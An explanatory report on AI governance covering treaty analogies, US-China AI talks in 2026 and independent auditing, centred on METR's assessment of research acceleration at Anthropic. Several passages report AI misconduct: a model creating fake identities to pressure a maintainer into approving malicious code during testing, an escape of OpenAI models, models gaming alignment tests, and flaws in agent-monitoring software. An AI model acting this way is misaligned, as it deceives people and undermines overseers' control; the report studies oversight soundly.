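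International rules are easier to enforce in aviation than in AI. Officials at a foreign airport can inspect an airliner or turn it away, while people can download an open-weight model from almost anywhere. Airlines also gain customers by being safe, and the victims of a crash are often their own passengers. A laboratory or army that wants a powerful model for its own research may not need foreign customers. Trade restrictions therefore suit commercial AI better than secret military or internal use, which may pose some of the greatest dangers.

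The United States also helped to create the aviation system and has used its market to enforce it. On AI, it has the most leverage of any country but is also the most opposed to an international regulator. Public support for international rules gives the administration little reason to change its position, since Americans were almost evenly split when they had to choose between national and international rules.

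### Are only weak agreements possible?

The Council of Europe's convention supports the view that governments agree only when a text demands little. Negotiators let states choose how to apply it to private companies, partly to keep the support of countries such as the United States. The United States signed but lost interest after an election, so the Europeans had accepted a weaker text without securing American ratification.

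The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows that a modest agreement can become a strong one. Its first version required rich countries only to halve their production and use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by the late 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. Every UN member has now joined.

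Several features of the protocol helped. A qualified majority of members could speed up cuts to gases already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. Expert panels regularly reported on the science and on available substitutes. Members restricted trade in the gases with countries outside the agreement, and rich states paid much of the cost for poorer ones. An AI treaty could copy all of these features. For example, it might start with a duty to report serious incidents and let a large majority add testing requirements later.

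The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had advantages that negotiators on AI lack. Scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer, while experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, so some of them profited from the ban. A frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model, except perhaps a safer one released later.

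Between the Bletchley and New Delhi AI summits, the number of countries endorsing a declaration roughly tripled, while attention to catastrophic risk declined. A weak first agreement may still be worthwhile, but it should include a procedure for strengthening it. Such a procedure would address part of the gap that the Delphi study found between the global governance that experts want and what they expect.

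### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers without needing the consent of nearly 200 governments. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their published accounts.

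The process resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first round took place in September, around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington, even though Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails. Xi urged that AI remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

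Both governments then published short statements with almost identical passages on AI. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main differences in the American text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and a promise of another exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. Neither passage limits what a company may build or requires anyone to test a model.

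American officials have since described more ambitious plans, none of which appears in those passages.

| Subject | Written statements, September | Officials' accounts, November |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The two sides expect to share methods for testing models before release |
| Incidents | Set up a communication channel | Each side should promptly warn the other about serious incidents |
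| Military AI | No commitment on AI, though China's list includes a planned memorandum on military crisis communication | Humans must take part in military decisions |

The plan to share testing methods comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's 10 November speech. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices", which is a forecast rather than a commitment. Sharing tests could help both countries, because a Chinese laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw early also protects Americans. But a detailed test for biological weapons or hacking could reveal how to make the weapons or carry out the attacks, so the two governments would probably start with less sensitive methods.

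Bessent made the strongest claim after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said in a television interview that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version might rule out an automatic defence against incoming missiles, which the second would probably allow. Being "involved" could also mean anything from approving each target to switching the system on.

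China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It quotes Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it doesn't commit the Chinese armed forces to anything. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower, but it is better evidence of agreement because both governments published it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the newer understanding would work in practice.

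BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a general agreement on guardrails, but Xinhua's account contains nothing that specific. The two countries' actions are more competitive than their statements. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent argued that human control of military AI has nothing to do with competition. This seems too optimistic, because an army that waits for human approval may react more slowly than one that doesn't, and neither side can check what the other's weapons do.

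The incident channel is more promising because neither country would have to give up an advantage or accept inspections. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks could leave one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). A quick message that a model had acted without orders might prevent retaliation, if the other side believed it.

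EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the escape of OpenAI's models in July would have been serious enough to report. A government can't warn anyone about an incident that a company hasn't disclosed to it, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules like those in California and the EU.

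Either side could also decline to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who had already used the channel for minor incidents would have more reason to trust a warning about a major one.

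## What can independent oversight bodies add?

An independent body can find problems that a developer has missed and disclose those that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. Its usefulness depends on what it can examine and whether anyone has to act on its findings.

### Four kinds of oversight body

| Kind of body | Example | Access to models | Power to compel | Who pays | After a bad finding |
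|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers agree to share | None | Taxpayers | Warns the developer and the government |
| Licensing agency | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (frontier AI has no equivalent) | Whatever it needs to decide on an application | Can refuse permission | Mostly licence holders, through compulsory fees | Withholds, suspends or revokes the licence |
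| Private auditor | METR, a non-profit evaluator | Depends on its agreement with the developer | None | Donors or the developer | Tells the developer and, if the agreement allows, the public |
| Government-approved private verifier | The verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act | Set by law | Relies on the government's penalties | The developer | Reports to the government, which can act |

The EU's AI Office falls between the first two rows. It can demand access to a model, and the Commission can restrict the model afterwards, but a developer doesn't need permission to release it.

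Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and several other countries followed. Some of their findings have led to quick fixes. In 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

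A company has its own reasons to fix a flaw that exposes its customers. It has less incentive to act on a finding that would delay a profitable release, and an institute that relies on voluntary access can't enforce a delay. Testing can also cause problems. During a test by the British institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

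Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is potentially the strongest protection of the four, but it delays safe models too. An agency without reliable tests might also grant licenses based on good paperwork rather than safety.

Approved private verifiers are an attempt to combine the state's authority with private expertise. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe a version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023):

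1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk.
2. It licenses private firms that can show their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer must hire one of these firms.
4. The government monitors the firms and withdraws the licences of those that are too lenient.

Private auditing firms could pay specialists more than a government can, and could compete to invent better tests. But they could also compete by being lenient, because developers choose which firm to hire. The government would therefore need officials who can recognise a bad audit, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to find elsewhere.

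### How experts rate audits

Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. Three measures had the agreement of more than 60% in all four of the risk areas studied:

- third-party audits of models before release
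- risk assessments before release
- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information

More than 40% of the experts also included these measures in their preferred combinations. Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023) had earlier surveyed 51 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that leading developers should have third parties audit their models.

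Both surveys recorded only how well experts expected audits to work, and most respondents specialised in AI risk or governance. More recent evidence is less direct, but the 44 organisations that ranked governance measures in 2025 put compulsory independent audits second.

Some specialists support outside scrutiny but doubt that anyone yet knows how to audit the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a company's alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, also call for better tools for measuring safety.

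An auditor can check fairly reliably whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to check whether passing those tests means the model is safe.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access in 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, capabilities may improve faster than companies can develop safeguards or governments can write rules. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems.

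The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try those models. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

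METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows the recent rate of improvement as a multiple of the earlier one, using figures reported in Bot Mutiny.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with different analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
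| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. It is less clear how far the result applies to messier work, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

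### Did Anthropic's August report understate the acceleration?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold applies only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would reach without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

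Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. The company was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

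METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

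Anthropic's public statement was therefore consistent with its best estimate, but it left out how uncertain that estimate was and how close it was to the threshold of 2. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so measurement alone couldn't show whether the company was above or below the threshold. When that decision depends so much on judgement, it matters who makes it and whether they disclose the uncertainty.

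### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

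That is a reasonable safety argument as well as a commercial one, but outsiders can't tell which redactions it justifies. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence on which METR's conclusions depended. The public therefore knows roughly how much it is taking on trust, which is better than a confident summary with no warning.

The two organisations have also worked together on different terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted little that was important to METR's conclusions. That report was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, whereas the November assessment was about the speed of Anthropic's research, which competitors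 would very much want to know. Voluntary access may produce less public evidence when that evidence is commercially valuable.

### What Anthropic did next

Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already happened and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, it said it had met the threshold.

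Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. That statement is compatible with the decision because it concerned only one model.

METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove it. Before METR published, Anthropic was already warning that it might soon meet the threshold, though it could have known METR's findings by then. US securities law also makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. This binding law may have created some of the pressure to be candid, especially as Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

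The policy calls for "eyes on everything" at the threshold, with Anthropic recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic also plans more security research and alignment testing. It was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision when it filed the prospectus. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed a July version as the latest.

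### How far can voluntary access go?

METR's assessment produced information that outsiders could not have worked out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone were compatible with steady progress and one unusual jump. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation untenable.

METR also criticised Anthropic, as it had before. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic still gave METR deep access three months later. This is some evidence that an auditor can criticise a company without losing access, although METR warns that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

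But Anthropic still controlled what METR could examine. Midway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion (Bot Mutiny). A statutory auditor could have insisted on that check, which would have been a useful test of Anthropic's promises to put more effort into safety.

The terms have since become somewhat stricter. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR's next report should show whether these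 terms make more evidence public. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but no law prevents it from ending any of these arrangements.

### Why some technical checks need an outsider

Testing before release covers only the version of the model that the developer supplies. Afterwards, the developer can modify the model, connect it to new tools or quietly replace it with another. *Beyond Training* rates twenty technical ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models while they run. Fifteen use technology that major providers have already deployed commercially, but this rating assumes that the company running the model cooperates.

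Cooperation matters because that company also produces the evidence. For example, an auditor might want to confirm that customers are using the same model that it tested:

1. The auditor records a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model.
2. Secure hardware in the data centre computes the fingerprint of the model that is running and signs the result.
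3. Someone compares the two fingerprints.

A company that compares the fingerprints itself can hide a mismatch. *Beyond Training* lists lying about which model is running and subverting the hardware's certification as threats. An outsider is much harder to fool if they keep the original fingerprint, choose when to check and verify the signature with the chip's manufacturer. The outsider doesn't need a copy of the model, which reduces the risk of leaks.

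A matching fingerprint still doesn't show how people use the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success. An auditor who tries only a few times could badly underestimate what a determined user could do. The computing thresholds in current law don't address this either, because they cover only training.

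Technical checks also have limits that an outside verifier can't remove. *Beyond Training* rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state running a model. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater reviewed seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

### Who pays the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly dependence on clients can distort an auditor's results, and how a government might reduce the problem. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system on a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

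Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several features at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

An AI law could copy these features by charging developers a compulsory fee and having a public body choose the auditor. The Illinois bill's ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but a developer that picks its own auditor can still avoid strict ones. METR relies on donations instead, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but donors might not pay for an audit of every developer every year.

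### Capture and scarce expertise

Companies can influence an auditor without paying it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work.

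Disclosure is useful, but it can't remove conflicts of interest. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked for developers or might want to. Government bodies face the same problem. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later criticised the regulator's weak oversight and those employees' conflicts of interest.

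Amodei has compared embedded AI evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. Even those powers don't guarantee prompt action. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

A shortage of experts limits how many audits are possible, although the number of experts needed may be manageable. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If a full annual audit required five investigations of that size, auditing eight developers would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or roughly 24 people working full time. A government could afford 24 salaries, but it might struggle to find that many suitable people who don't already work for a developer. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face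 told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Can auditors keep secrets?

Developers worry that auditors will leak valuable methods or information that could help an attacker. METR (2026) tries to prevent this by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and restricting who can see the most sensitive material. These precautions reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, and each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks.

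Greater secrecy also makes an audit less useful to the public. One solution is to give a regulator the full report and publish a shorter version, as the EU's code does with safety frameworks. Officials could then judge whether the redactions hid anything important. The United States has no such arrangement for METR's assessments. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. Congress could get the evidence once this way, but a subpoena would be a clumsy substitute for a regular duty to report.

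### Audits that test very little

A clean audit can be worse than no audit if people trust it but the auditor barely checked. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. TÜV Rheinland, a private firm authorised to certify medical devices, repeatedly approved the company's quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance, which gave the company time to hide the silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants. EU law has since required such certifiers to make surprise visits.

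An AI audit could fail in the same way if it covered a company's documents but not its models. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, did test a real system at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, so a follow-up visit would be useful.

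Audits also need an authority that checks whether they happen. New York City has required independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, but the law left employers considerable freedom to decide whether it applied to them. In 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

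### Who supports each kind of body?

Leading developers mainly support audits they arrange themselves, such as those promised in the White House accord. Many civil society groups want compulsory audits, and August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, also calls for oversight that doesn't depend on the industry's permission. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose government-approved verifiers, as in their June draft.

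The British government funds its testing institute but has not given it the power to compel developers. Licensing has fewer prominent supporters than it had in 2023, when the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models. OpenAI also supported licensing that year but now opposes it.

The public supports oversight in general but is less enthusiastic about a new body to provide it. In the Melbourne survey, 64% supported a dedicated regulator, but it ranked last of five options. Some people may find this option less clear than a law, because the name "independent AI regulator" doesn't indicate whether the body could ban a model or only write reports. Others may think that existing regulators can supervise AI in hospitals and banks, or that a new agency would be expensive and easily captured by industry.

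How highly respondents rank an oversight body also depends on the alternatives a survey offers. Computer science professors in the Axios survey ranked a federal agency first, perhaps because it can employ specialists and the only other American institutions listed were Congress and the White House. The Melbourne survey instead compared a dedicated regulator with options such as international law and co-regulation, which could also need a specialised body to enforce them.
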